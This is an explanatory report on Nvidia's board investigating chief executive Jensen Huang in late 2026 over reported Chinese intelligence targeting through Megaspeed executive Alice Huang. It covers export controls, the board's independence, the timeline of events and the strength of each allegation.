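# Nvidia's board investigation of Jensen Huang over a reported foreign intelligence effort

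## Nvidia, its board and the events of October to December 2026

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips that run many of the world's largest artificial-intelligence systems. On Sunday 8 November 2026 its board of directors announced an independent investigation, after press reports that its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November and repeated, in Nvidia's announcement that day, that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion".

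The reports concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to coverage gathered in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026). Nobody has proved this publicly, and China rejects it.

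### Nvidia's chips and why Washington controls them

Nvidia became known for graphics processors, the chips that draw the images in video games. A graphics processor performs thousands of small calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor works through a few very quickly. Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, which splits easily into small calculations that can run side by side. Graphics processors therefore suited AI very well, and Nvidia rebuilt its business around AI. It now sells whole racks of linked processors for data centres, the buildings where cloud companies and AI developers keep their computers. Its newest generation, Vera Rubin, was shipping in November to cloud operators such as CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That page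 summarises Nvidia's Form 8-K of 17 November. US-listed companies use Form 8-K to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue, or about 93%. Just over half of all revenue, $60.1 billion, came from "hyperscale" customers, the handful of companies that run the biggest data centres. Newsroom America put Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion on 9 November. At that value, a one per cent move in the share price changes shareholders' wealth by $45 billion, which partly explains why so many people outside the company took an interest in who ran it.

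Those results do not show how the crisis affected the business, because the quarter closed two weeks before the investigation opened. The forecast is more informative. Five days after Jensen Huang resigned, the company, now under an interim chief executive, projected revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from selling data-centre computing to China.

That assumption reflects US policy. An AI system trained on Nvidia's best chips can serve an army or an intelligence service as well as a business, so the US government has tried to keep the most advanced ones out of Chinese hands through export controls. These rules require a licence to sell certain chips to China and some other destinations, or forbid the sale. Enforcement is hard because the chips pass through other companies after Nvidia sells them. Computer manufacturers build them into larger systems, which go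 to data centres and cloud providers. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that US lawmakers worry Chinese companies get restricted chips through intermediaries in South-East Asia, or rent their computing power remotely. A data-centre company in Singapore is the sort of customer that prompts both worries.

President Donald Trump had negotiated a deal under which the government would receive 25% of Nvidia's revenue from sales of less advanced chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang testimony* (Bomey and Curi, 2026). The federal government thus had a security reason to restrict Nvidia's trade with China and a financial reason to let some of it continue. Jensen Huang has publicly argued for letting some of it continue, telling senators in December that American companies should be free to sell older generations of their technology abroad where the government permits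 it.

### Jensen Huang and the board before the crisis

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had led it for 33 years when he resigned. He was president, chief executive and a member of the board, and few companies have depended so visibly on one person. In January he said, "There will never be one like me" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*). Three of his relatives work at the company. When he left, the board had no permanent successor ready. Nvidia announced that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, would stand in while the directors began a search inside and outside the company.

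Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company on their behalf. The directors approve the largest decisions and choose the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. Most directors have other careers. They know the company mainly through meetings and papers, and management prepares most of the papers. This division of labour is normally sensible, but it means that directors can be slow to learn something the chief executive would rather keep private.

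Stock-exchange rules require most of the directors at a company like Nvidia to be independent. An independent director is not an executive of the company and has no material tie to it, such as recent employment, payments from the company or family connections. The rules do not limit years of service, and a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify anyone. A director can therefore formally qualify as independent after decades of working alongside the same chief executive.

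Nvidia's board members had a combined 161 years of service, according to a New York Times count that Stanciuc cites. Two of them, Tench Coxe and Harvey Jones, had been on the board since 1993, as long as Jensen Huang. Coxe came from Sutter Hill Ventures, which with Sequoia Capital led a $2 million investment in the new company that year. Sequoia's investor, Mark Stevens, also joined the board, left in 2006 and returned in 2008. Brooke Seawell, a former finance chief of the software company Synopsys, joined in 1997. Their long service means these directors know the business better than any newcomer could, but it is also the first thing a sceptic will raise when they have to judge the man they have backed since the beginning.

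The board had no chair. A chair leads the board's meetings, sets their agenda and speaks for the directors, and at many American companies the chief executive also holds that title. When no outsider is chair, the independent directors usually choose one of themselves as lead independent director, to run the meetings that the chief executive does not attend and pass their views on to him. Stephen Neal held this role at Nvidia. On 12 November the board appointed Nvidia's first chair, Jones, a former chief executive of Synopsys.

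The importance of the missing chair is debatable, because a lead independent director can do most of the same work. Nvidia's lack of a chief compliance officer, the executive who oversees whether employees follow the law and the company's own rules, looks more serious. A compliance officer with direct access to the directors is one of the few people who might tell them bad news about a chief executive without going through him. The board announced a search for one on 23 November, the day it reinstated Jensen Huang.

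### Why the board could not leave the inquiry to management

An internal investigation is a company's inquiry into possible wrongdoing by its own people. The company's own lawyers or personnel staff can handle an ordinary matter, such as a suspect expense claim or a complaint about a sales manager. They collect the records, question the people involved and report to someone senior. This is reasonable as long as whoever receives the report outranks the person it concerns.

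Nobody in management ranks high enough to investigate a chief executive. The company's top lawyer, head of personnel and finance chief all report to him or to someone who does, and he has a say in their pay and can usually dismiss them. Some of them may also be witnesses. If the question is how Nvidia treated a particular customer, the managers who approved the sales would be reviewing their own decisions. An employee with awkward information would also have to wonder how soon the chief executive would hear of it. Managers might still conduct an honest inquiry, but outsiders would have no good way of knowing whether they had.

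Investigating a chief executive is the directors' job. Because he is usually a director himself, they give the work to a committee that excludes him. The committee's members are part-timers without investigative training, so they hire a law firm, called outside counsel. Ideally the firm has few ties to the company's management and does not depend on it for future work. The lawyers gather the evidence and report to the committee, and the board decides what to do.

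Nvidia adopted this structure from the first day, announcing on 8 November that a committee of independent directors would oversee the investigation with help from independent outside counsel. Two days later it named Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz, as that counsel.

Even with the right structure, the lawyers face some difficulties. Between 8 and 12 November, and again from 23 November, Jensen Huang was the superior of every Nvidia employee they might want to question. They have much weaker powers than a prosecutor. They can read the company's email and records, and the company can discipline an employee who refuses to talk to them, but they cannot compel outsiders to talk. Alice Huang never has to meet them. US intelligence agencies will decide what, if anything, to share.

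Given these limits, the investigation is well placed to find out what Jensen Huang told his directors, what he may have passed on from company systems, and how Nvidia handled Megaspeed's orders, but not to settle whether Alice Huang was an intelligence asset (a person who gives information or help to an intelligence service, formally employed or not). Any conclusive evidence on that is probably in government files.

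### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late October | First press reporting on the matter |
| 8 November | Board announces the investigation; Jensen Huang writes to staff |
| 10 November | Independent directors hire Joon H. Kim and Wachtell Lipton |
| 12 November | Board announces Jensen Huang's resignation |
| 17 November | Quarterly results and earnings call |
| 23 November | Board reinstates Jensen Huang |
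| 24 November | Staff meeting |
| 1 December | House lawmakers interview Jensen Huang in private |
| 2 December | Fox Business reports Justice Department subpoenas to Nvidia |
| 3 December | Jensen Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee |
| 17 December (planned) | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick due before the same committee |

Jensen Huang gave his first public account in a letter of 8 November, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. He wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, apologised to his family and colleagues, and promised to cooperate fully with the investigation. He did not name the woman or describe her work.

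Huang resigned four days later, but the board apparently kept the inquiry open even though he no longer worked there. On 13 November, *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the inquiry would continue. The board reinstated him after 11 days out of office. This was only 13 days after counsel was hired, so the board did not have the results of a finished investigation when it took him back. It also gave no date for finishing the investigation when it reinstated him.

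The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his opening statement, he denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). The Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later, and its title, "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", focused on chips. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, similarly said in her opening remarks that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" but about how he had, she alleged, spent years putting national security at risk for profit, and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

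News of a criminal inquiry emerged between the two sessions. *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) cited a source who said that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on Nvidia as part of its work on illegal chip exports, and that Nvidia was not the target. A department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or the company. Senators nonetheless raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, and the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

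## What the reporting alleges and what has been established

Nvidia's board opened its investigation into reports that Jensen Huang had been the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", a phrase quoted in Scripps News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). Read literally, the phrase covers only whether he was targeted. An intelligence service can target a person who never notices and never gives it anything useful, so the lawyers could conclude that Huang was targeted and find no fault with him. They could also find that he was not targeted but had done favours for a customer because he was involved with one of its executives.

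Much of the coverage does not distinguish between four claims: that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset, that her relationship with Jensen Huang was part of a Chinese operation, that secrets reached Beijing through her, and that the relationship affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and so does the board's ability to check them.

### The New York Times reports

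Nearly all of the reporting traces back to The New York Times, which investigated in October 2025, a year before the crisis, whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. Alice Huang was already part of that story. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, she was little known in the industry, led Megaspeed in 2024, and went to a party with Jensen Huang that year at Computex, Taiwan's computer trade fair. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

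The spying allegation followed on Thursday 29 October 2026. The newspaper reported that US intelligence officials had determined that Alice Huang was passing information to officials in Beijing and had developed a "close relationship" with Jensen Huang, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). The officials learned of the association because they had Alice Huang under surveillance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target Of China Spy Plot* (2026).

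Moon (2026), in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, described reports on 7 November that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recruited Alice Huang. By then, US officials were also describing the relationship as romantic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency*, noted that the New York Times extended the allegation to other people at Megaspeed on 8 December. Shalev (2026), in *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer*, reported that several current and former executives had kept in contact with the ministry and that officials suspect some of them of working for it. The Times named none of them.

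Dozens of outlets have repeated these reports, mostly relying on the same newspaper's conversations with unnamed US officials. Those officials may well be right, and the newspaper presumably had good reasons to trust them. But repeating their assessment adds no evidence for it, so the investigators should count it only once.

### What Trump knew, and whether anyone warned Nvidia

The New York Times also reported that officials had briefed President Trump on their findings and that he took no action. Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, also wrote that Trump reportedly chose to do nothing. Mesa (2026), in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*, dated the reported briefing to late 2025, so the officials had presumably formed their view of Alice Huang by then.

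Trump's account has been vaguer. On 31 October he told reporters he "didn't know about the specific thing", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US looking ‘closely’ at report Nvidia CEO is target* (2026). On 9 November he said he had learned of the allegations "not too long ago". When a reporter asked about an intelligence memo on Alice Huang, he said somebody might have mentioned it but it had not made much of an impact on him. He also said he had not heard about the matter during his trip to China in May.

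The next day the New York Times reported an episode that contradicts this. On 13 May 2026 Trump was flying to Beijing, and Jensen Huang was due to join him at a refuelling stop in Alaska. *The Spy, the Chipmaker, and the President* (Sellers, 2026) recounts that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, took the intelligence to Trump before Huang boarded. It concerned a romantic relationship between Huang and a woman suspected of spying for China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*. Trump may have forgotten. He also has a personal interest in the matter, since he owns Nvidia shares and the company gave $25 million towards his White House ballroom.

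Whether anyone in government told Nvidia about the suspicions matters more to the board than what Trump knew. Jensen Huang said on 29 October that nobody had informed him of any suspicions about Alice Huang. A company spokesperson told ABC News that Nvidia was confident the government would tell it about anyone believed to be a threat to American industry. If the reporting is right, that confidence was misplaced, because officials had held their view for about a year, during which the president took Jensen Huang to Beijing.

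It would be unfair to blame Nvidia's directors for ignoring an assessment if nobody showed it to them. Joon H. Kim's team can check whether anyone did, because a government warning would probably have gone through Nvidia's legal or security staff and left a record. Whether the directors should have known about the relationship is a separate question, because they could have found out about it without US intelligence.

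### Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence

The claim that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset rests on the judgement of US intelligence officials. Analysts make such judgements from incomplete evidence, which often includes intercepted messages that they will not publish. A sound assessment can still fall well short of the proof a court would require. Nobody outside government can currently tell how strong this assessment is.

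The accounts also differ in how strongly they word the allegation. *What we know* (2026) says US intelligence determined that she was gathering information for Beijing. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), an earlier account of the 29 October report, says only that the government was investigating her and that she "may have been serving as a Chinese agent". By December, NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described her as someone who, according to US officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency, which is a much weaker claim than working for one. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese executive with a stake in advanced chips might well have such contact without having sought it.

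Reuters could not independently verify the intelligence allegation or find out where Alice Huang was. It had reviewed more than 30 financial records, corporate filings and company documents for a profile that appeared as The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying on Nvidia* (2026). The news agency AFP found little public information about her for its own profile, CNA's *Who is Alice Huang, Chinese exec accused of spying on Nvidia CEO?* (2026). It found an online profile listing jobs at the bank HSBC and the broadcasters CCTV and Hunan TV, but could not confirm them.

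Alice Huang's business history is better documented. *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) draws on documents compiled by Tesari AI, a national security start-up. In the 2010s, Alice Huang worked at Shanghai Hexi Investment Management, a firm with investment links to the Chinese game developer 7Road. She sold a cloud business to 7Road in 2019. In March 2023, 7Road's Singapore subsidiary became Megaspeed, with Alice Huang as managing director and her own company as sole owner. Swiftdata bought Megaspeed that November, and she resigned soon afterwards.

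The filings suggest that Alice Huang ran Megaspeed for less than a year, but she may have run it for much longer. Employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept leading the business after she resigned. One told Culper Research, which published an investigation of Nvidia's China business in May 2026, that she was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so its findings need checking. But Megaspeed's own account also puts her departure later than the filings do. The company announced in November that she had left in 2025, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

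The investigators can resolve part of this from Nvidia's emails and meeting records, which should show whether its sales staff kept dealing with her after 2023 and whether they thought of her as the owner, an adviser or the person in charge.

The 8 December report makes it more plausible that the Ministry of State Security took an interest in Megaspeed. It is weaker evidence about Alice Huang, because an intelligence service with several contacts in a company has less need of any one of them. Officials' suspicions about her unnamed colleagues are also at least as hard to check as their suspicions about her.

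China has rejected the allegation from the start. On 30 October Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the reports baseless and "purely slanderous smears against China". The ministry repeated the denial on 9 November, after the board had opened its investigation. Outsiders can learn very little from these denials, because a government would deny running an agent whether or not it had one.

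Alice Huang did not respond when ABC News asked for comment in October, and her silence is just as hard to interpret. Megaspeed did not respond then either, but it has since denied wrongdoing and opened an internal investigation led by outside lawyers. The investigation could produce useful records, particularly about her role, but Kim cannot compel Megaspeed to hand them over, and the company has reason to be careful about what it shares.

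### The relationship as an operation

Even if the officials are right that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, that would not show that the ministry arranged her relationship with Jensen Huang. Intelligence services sometimes send someone to start a romance with a target, but they also approach people who already know a target. In that case, the relationship may have begun for ordinary reasons and the service may have exploited it later.

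The reporting suggests a deliberate operation aimed at Jensen Huang. According to Scribner, the New York Times reported that the ministry recruited Alice Huang to find out about him and to influence his feelings about selling AI chips to Chinese firms. But Scribner's account does not date the recruitment. If the ministry recruited her before she met him, the case for an operation is strong. If it approached her after photographs of the two began to circulate, it looks more like the ministry made use of an existing relationship.

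There is good evidence that the two knew each other socially. Reuters released a photograph of them together in Taipei in June 2024. According to a photo caption in The Business Times' *What to know about the China spy allegations involving Nvidia CEO* (2026), they were also at a restaurant dinner there on 22 May 2025. The pictures are consistent with every version of the story, including the innocent one Nvidia first gave.

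The alleged aim of influencing Jensen Huang would be particularly hard to prove. He has long argued for selling Nvidia's chips in China, and in January 2026 he persuaded Trump to allow more of those sales. But the company stood to make a lot of money from them, and almost any chief executive in his position would have lobbied for the same policy, so the lobbying is very weak evidence that someone influenced him. An unexplained change of position soon after a meeting with Alice Huang would be stronger evidence, and the investigators could look for one in his correspondence.

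### What she might have learned

The claim that secrets reached Beijing has the least public evidence. US officials reportedly believe that Alice Huang gave information to the Chinese government, but Scribner found it unclear what that information was and whether any of it came from Jensen Huang. Any such information could have been industry gossip or details of Megaspeed's business or Jensen Huang's moods and opinions, which might interest an intelligence service without being Nvidia secrets.

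Jensen Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he never gave her confidential or sensitive information. The board has said it has no reason to believe she obtained trade secrets. Both statements are some evidence, but Huang has a strong interest in the answer, and the board made its statement at the start of its inquiry.

"Trade secrets" is also too narrow a description of what Huang knew. A chip company's trade secrets include its designs and manufacturing methods, and a chief executive would be an unlikely source of those. He would know when products were due, which customers would get scarce chips first and how negotiations with suppliers were going. He had also advised Trump on AI policy, so he may have known what the administration was considering on export controls. That information does not belong to Nvidia, so an assurance about the company's trade secrets would not cover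 it.

Kim's team can search Jensen Huang's company email, messages and file transfers for anything sent to Alice Huang. If it finds a confidential document, that would largely settle whether there was a leak. If it finds nothing, it will have ruled out only leaks through channels that leave records on company systems. The two also met in person, and such conversations usually go unrecorded, so the lawyers could hardly conclude that no leak occurred, only that they found no evidence of one.

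### Megaspeed as a customer

The claim that the alleged relationship affected Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed could be true even if there was no espionage, and most of the evidence should be in Nvidia's files. If Jensen Huang gave a customer special treatment because of an affair with one of its executives, that would be serious misconduct even if she had never met a Chinese official.

Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in 2023 and then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. According to NPR, Jensen Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

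Jensen Huang had dinner with Alice Huang in Taipei on 22 May 2025, months after he learned that the government was investigating the company she was said to run, and only weeks before Nvidia stopped selling to it. A chief executive may have good reasons to meet a customer under suspicion, but most would consult a lawyer first, and the investigators should ask whether he did.

Jensen Huang learned of the government's investigation at least five months before the sales ban. An investigation does not prove an offence, and Nvidia needed time to make its own checks, but the delay could also suggest that he was protecting his friend's company. Simple favouritism would not easily explain why Nvidia eventually stopped selling to such a large customer. The lawyers could test for favouritism by comparing Megaspeed with other customers that came under suspicion. They would want to know how long Nvidia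 took to stop selling to those other customers, whether it inspected them more strictly than Megaspeed, and whether Huang took part in the decisions.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, defended the company's checks to the House on 2 December, saying inspections had shown Megaspeed to be a real cloud business, according to Shalev. That may be true, but a real cloud business can also divert chips. Lawmakers complained that his testimony left "more questions" about how Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, Stanciuc reported. By then US authorities had barred Megaspeed from buying advanced AI chips, according to Digital Journal's *Megaspeed* (2026).

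### Jensen Huang's changing account

Jensen Huang first answered the allegations in an interview on 29 October, the day they appeared. He said his interactions with Alice Huang had been "related to Megaspeed" and were "completely normal and not unusual". *Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties normal amid Washington's spy probe* (Yang, 2026) also reported that he denied any irregularity. Nvidia's spokesperson told ABC News that meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job.

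Ten days later, in his letter to staff, he admitted infidelity but named neither Alice Huang nor Megaspeed. Her name came from the press. He wrote that he supported the investigation into the national security concerns raised in news reports, and that he was committed to protecting Nvidia and supporting America's national security. Some coverage went further than the letter. Scribner, for example, wrote that he had used it to admit to a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

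At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang said he had not told Nvidia's board about an affair with a Chinese businesswoman, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions at contentious Senate hearing* (2026). In the context of the hearing, the woman was plainly Alice Huang. His 29 October statement that their interactions had been about Megaspeed was therefore misleading at best.

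His account of Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed has a similar problem. In the October interview, he said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one". In December, he told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of those deployments. Both statements could be true if Nvidia overcame the resistance and finished the count, and inspection records should show whether it did.

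Jensen Huang has been consistent on the central allegation. After speaking to him on 9 November, Trump said Huang "had absolutely no idea" she was a spy, and Huang has since told Congress that he did not believe she was one. This could easily be true, as a competent agent would not have told him. It is also compatible with the US assessment, which concerns what she did rather than what he knew. Because of the misleading October statement, the investigators should not rely on his word where they can find a document. That statement does not prove that his other denials are false, since people lie about affairs for reasons unrelated to espionage.

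The firmest of the damaging facts so far is that Huang did not tell the board about his romantic involvement with someone connected to a very large customer, because he has admitted this himself. Companies ask executives to disclose such conflicts of interest so that someone else can make the affected decisions. Nvidia's directors had no chance to arrange that. It is not yet established when the affair began and ended, or whether any director learned of it another way.

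### Relationships with employees

Separate allegations concern [executive]'s conduct inside [company]. On the evening of 10 November, [newspaper] reported that he had also had an affair with an employee who reported directly to him. The date comes from [source], a commentary hostile to the company. On 24 November, the day after his reinstatement, [executive] admitted that he had broken the company's code of conduct. By December, [broadcaster] was referring to reports of multiple extramarital affairs.

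These reports affect the espionage question in two opposing ways. If he had affairs in which no foreign government played a part, an affair with Alice Huang would be less remarkable and therefore weaker evidence of an operation. But a habit of secret relationships would also make a powerful man an attractive target, because an intelligence service that knew of it could exploit it or threaten to expose him.

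They also complicate the lawyers' work. Anyone who reports directly to a chief executive is likely to be senior and may know how he handled important customers, so an investigator would ordinarily want to interview that person early. But this potential witness may have had a relationship with the man under investigation, who can once again influence her pay and career.

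## The board's announcement of 8 November and the first reactions

Nvidia's board announced the investigation in a six-sentence statement on the company's website. The statement came hours after Jensen Huang's letter to staff, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission* (2026). Five days later the company had still not disclosed who set the inquiry's scope, as YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) noted. For that first week, the statement was the best public guide to what the directors thought they were investigating.

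### What the directors wrote

The board cited "recent reporting" that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, which casts him as a victim. It did not mention anything he might have done himself, nor did it mention Alice Huang, Megaspeed, export controls or the infidelity he had admitted that day.

The omission looked odd after 17 November, when Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with Nvidia's code of conduct. The board had never announced that it was investigating such behaviour. Jones's remark appears in *A trillion-dollar day is not a governance verdict* (Robinson, 2026), an opinion article by a former chief legal officer of the fund manager Vanguard.

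The directors also promised that a committee of independent directors would oversee the work with "outside independent counsel". They named nobody, and did not hire their counsel, Joon H. Kim, until two days later. This is a small fault, and the promise was still useful because the board could hardly go back on it in public. A bigger problem is that the statement came from the whole board, which still included Huang on 8 November. It is unclear whether he had any say in the wording. The notice of Kim's hiring, which NVIDIA also published, came from "the independent members" of the board. Stanciuc reported that a spokesman also said Huang would have no part in choosing the lawyers. It would have been useful for the board to say this in its own statement.

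The directors then called US national and economic security "paramount to the interests of NVIDIA and its shareholders". They were presumably addressing the US government. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they need a business reason to put national security first. They have a good one, because Nvidia needs export licences, which a distrustful government could refuse. But nobody could check whether the board was acting on this statement.

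The most disputed passage is the directors' assurance that they had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or "NVIDIA secrets", though their inquiry would "examine all available information". The term "NVIDIA secrets" is usefully broad because it covers commercial plans as well as trade secrets. "All available information" is also broad, so Kim's team can cite it if a manager objects that Megaspeed's orders have nothing to do with espionage.

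The board ended its statement by saying that Huang had committed to cooperate and that it had confidence in "Jensen and his leadership team". His cooperation matters because the lawyers may want messages from his personal phone, which the company cannot simply take. The directors offered "further updates as appropriate" but did not commit to a date or to publishing any findings.

### Whether the board prejudged the inquiry

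Critics object that the directors gave a view on the central question before anyone had examined it. YAC News, a campaigning site, put this most bluntly, writing that the board offered its assurance "before it had hired anyone to find out". The site is right about the timing, but its headline claim that the board "dismissed" national security risks goes too far, because the directors promised to look into them in the same sentence as the assurance. Lin (2026), in *‘Stay, with less’*, made the point about timing more mildly, noting that the board had backed Huang before the investigation was complete.

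Kim reports to directors who have already told the public what they expect him to find. If he discovers a leak, they will have to admit they were wrong to reassure investors. If he finds none, sceptics will say he gave his clients the answer they wanted, so even an honest exoneration will do less to clear Huang's name.

The board's assurance that it had confidence in the chief executive and the managers around him may also have discouraged employees with awkward information about him from coming forward. Some may already have had reason to doubt that speaking up would help. According to Robinson, Nvidia acknowledged in a filing of 4 December that hotline reports involving a former executive had not been properly escalated.

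The best defence of the directors is that on Sunday 8 November they reported what they knew and promised to find out more, without giving a verdict. Markets would open the next morning, and Nvidia's customers, who share their plans with it long before announcing them, would want to know whether those plans had reached Beijing. If the directors had seen no sign of a leak, it was reasonable to say so, and silence on the point might have caused needless panic.

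The directors also had no successor ready. Lin describes an unusually flat company, in which dozens of people report directly to Huang. Any hint that the board's support was wavering would have raised the question of who could replace him.

The wording partly supports this defence, because "no reason to believe" is weaker than "found no evidence", which would imply that somebody had searched. But the directors gave no grounds for their belief, and people who have not looked for a leak will usually have no reason to believe in one. Investors would assume that the board had checked something, but nobody outside the company can tell what it checked.

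The directors may simply have relied on management. *Trump Goes Hard to Bat for Nvidia CEO Amid Affair* (Kaloi, 2026) reports that when the spying allegation appeared in October, Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said regional cloud customers received ordinary business information, no sensitive trade secrets and nothing relevant to national security. Even if accurate, his statement does not cover what Huang might have told Alice Huang in private. Rizzo had also called their interactions "not unusual or unexpected", but ten days later Huang apologised for an affair, so the directors had a very recent example of a company reassurance that proved unreliable.

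Nvidia had earlier said that a review found no evidence of chip diversion. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, Tian (2026) and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale ask who conducted the review that cleared Megaspeed, and whether the reviewers reported to independent directors or to management. If only management saw the review, the board's assurance relied on management's account of it. Tian and Sonnenfeld are not hostile to Huang, whom they call a visionary genius and who contributed to a book that Sonnenfeld co-wrote.

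Of the assurance's two claims, the one about national security was weaker. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of chips over two years, according to New York Times figures cited by International Business Times. It was under US investigation for possible diversion, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in 2025. This is some reason to think chips might have reached China, though it isn't proof. Diverted chips could harm national security even if nobody leaked a secret.

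The declaration of confidence is even harder to defend, because the directors were judging the man under investigation, along with managers who might be witnesses, rather than reporting a fact. If they wanted to tell customers that Nvidia would keep running normally, they could have said that Huang remained chief executive. The company was already saying this separately. ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026) quoted it as saying that he was "committed to continuing to lead NVIDIA".

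The confidence also soon looked misplaced, as Huang was out within four days. In the 4 December filing, Nvidia acknowledged that senior management had failed to set an appropriate tone and to report relationships as company policy required. The assurance about secrets has held up better so far, since no public evidence shows that any leaked.

### The other ways to open an inquiry

A board in this position can keep the inquiry quiet, announce it without comment, or announce it with an assurance.

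US securities rules do not generally require a company to announce an internal investigation, but the board could not realistically stay silent once Huang had sent a letter that referred to this one. The allegation had already been in the newspapers for ten days. Secrecy lets lawyers copy emails and phones before anyone has a motive to delete things, and it protects the reputation of an executive who turns out to be innocent. But it works best when the allegation is also private, such as a complaint to a hotline.

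A bare announcement avoids committing the directors to a view and makes their eventual findings easier to believe, but people read meaning into whatever it leaves out. Reporters would have asked whether the board still supported Huang, and "no comment" would itself have made headlines. Because Nvidia depends so heavily on Huang, the doubt could have cost shareholders a lot of money, at least for a while.

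An assurance answers those fears directly, and it is a good choice if the board has done enough work to support it. Without that work, it creates legal and reputational risks. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the company formed that opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The resemblance to Nvidia's press release is concerning, though it is uncertain whether a court would apply the same reasoning to it.

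A neutral version of the announcement might have read:

> The independent directors have opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Jensen Huang, and into any related conduct at NVIDIA. They will hire outside counsel to carry it out. Mr Huang remains chief executive and has agreed to cooperate. The directors will take no view until counsel has reported.

This would not have reassured customers. Some investors would have taken "no view" as a withdrawal of support, and Nvidia's shares might have fallen further than the 4.3% they lost on Monday even with the assurance. But the inquiry would have openly covered Huang's conduct, and Kim would have started work without his clients having publicly predicted the outcome. When Huang resigned, the directors would also have been spared the embarrassment of having declared confidence in him.

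If the board wanted to reassure customers, it could have added something it had checked, for instance that security staff had reviewed the files sent to Megaspeed and found nothing improper. If nobody had checked by 8 November, the directors should have left the assurance out.

### Scholars, analysts and the president

On 9 November the news site GV Wire published a column on whether Huang was too powerful for Nvidia to punish. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, told Lin that in most big corporate scandals the chief executive is replaced or goes on leave during the investigation. She doubted that a "captive board", whose members had grown rich through Nvidia and worked with Huang for decades, had the heart to "question, censure, or sanction" him.

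Huang's resignation, announced the day after Lin's article appeared, seemed to prove Pozner wrong, but his return 11 days later suggested she was at least partly right. She had also argued that Nvidia's flat structure kept potential successors from emerging, which would help explain why the board struggled to do without him.

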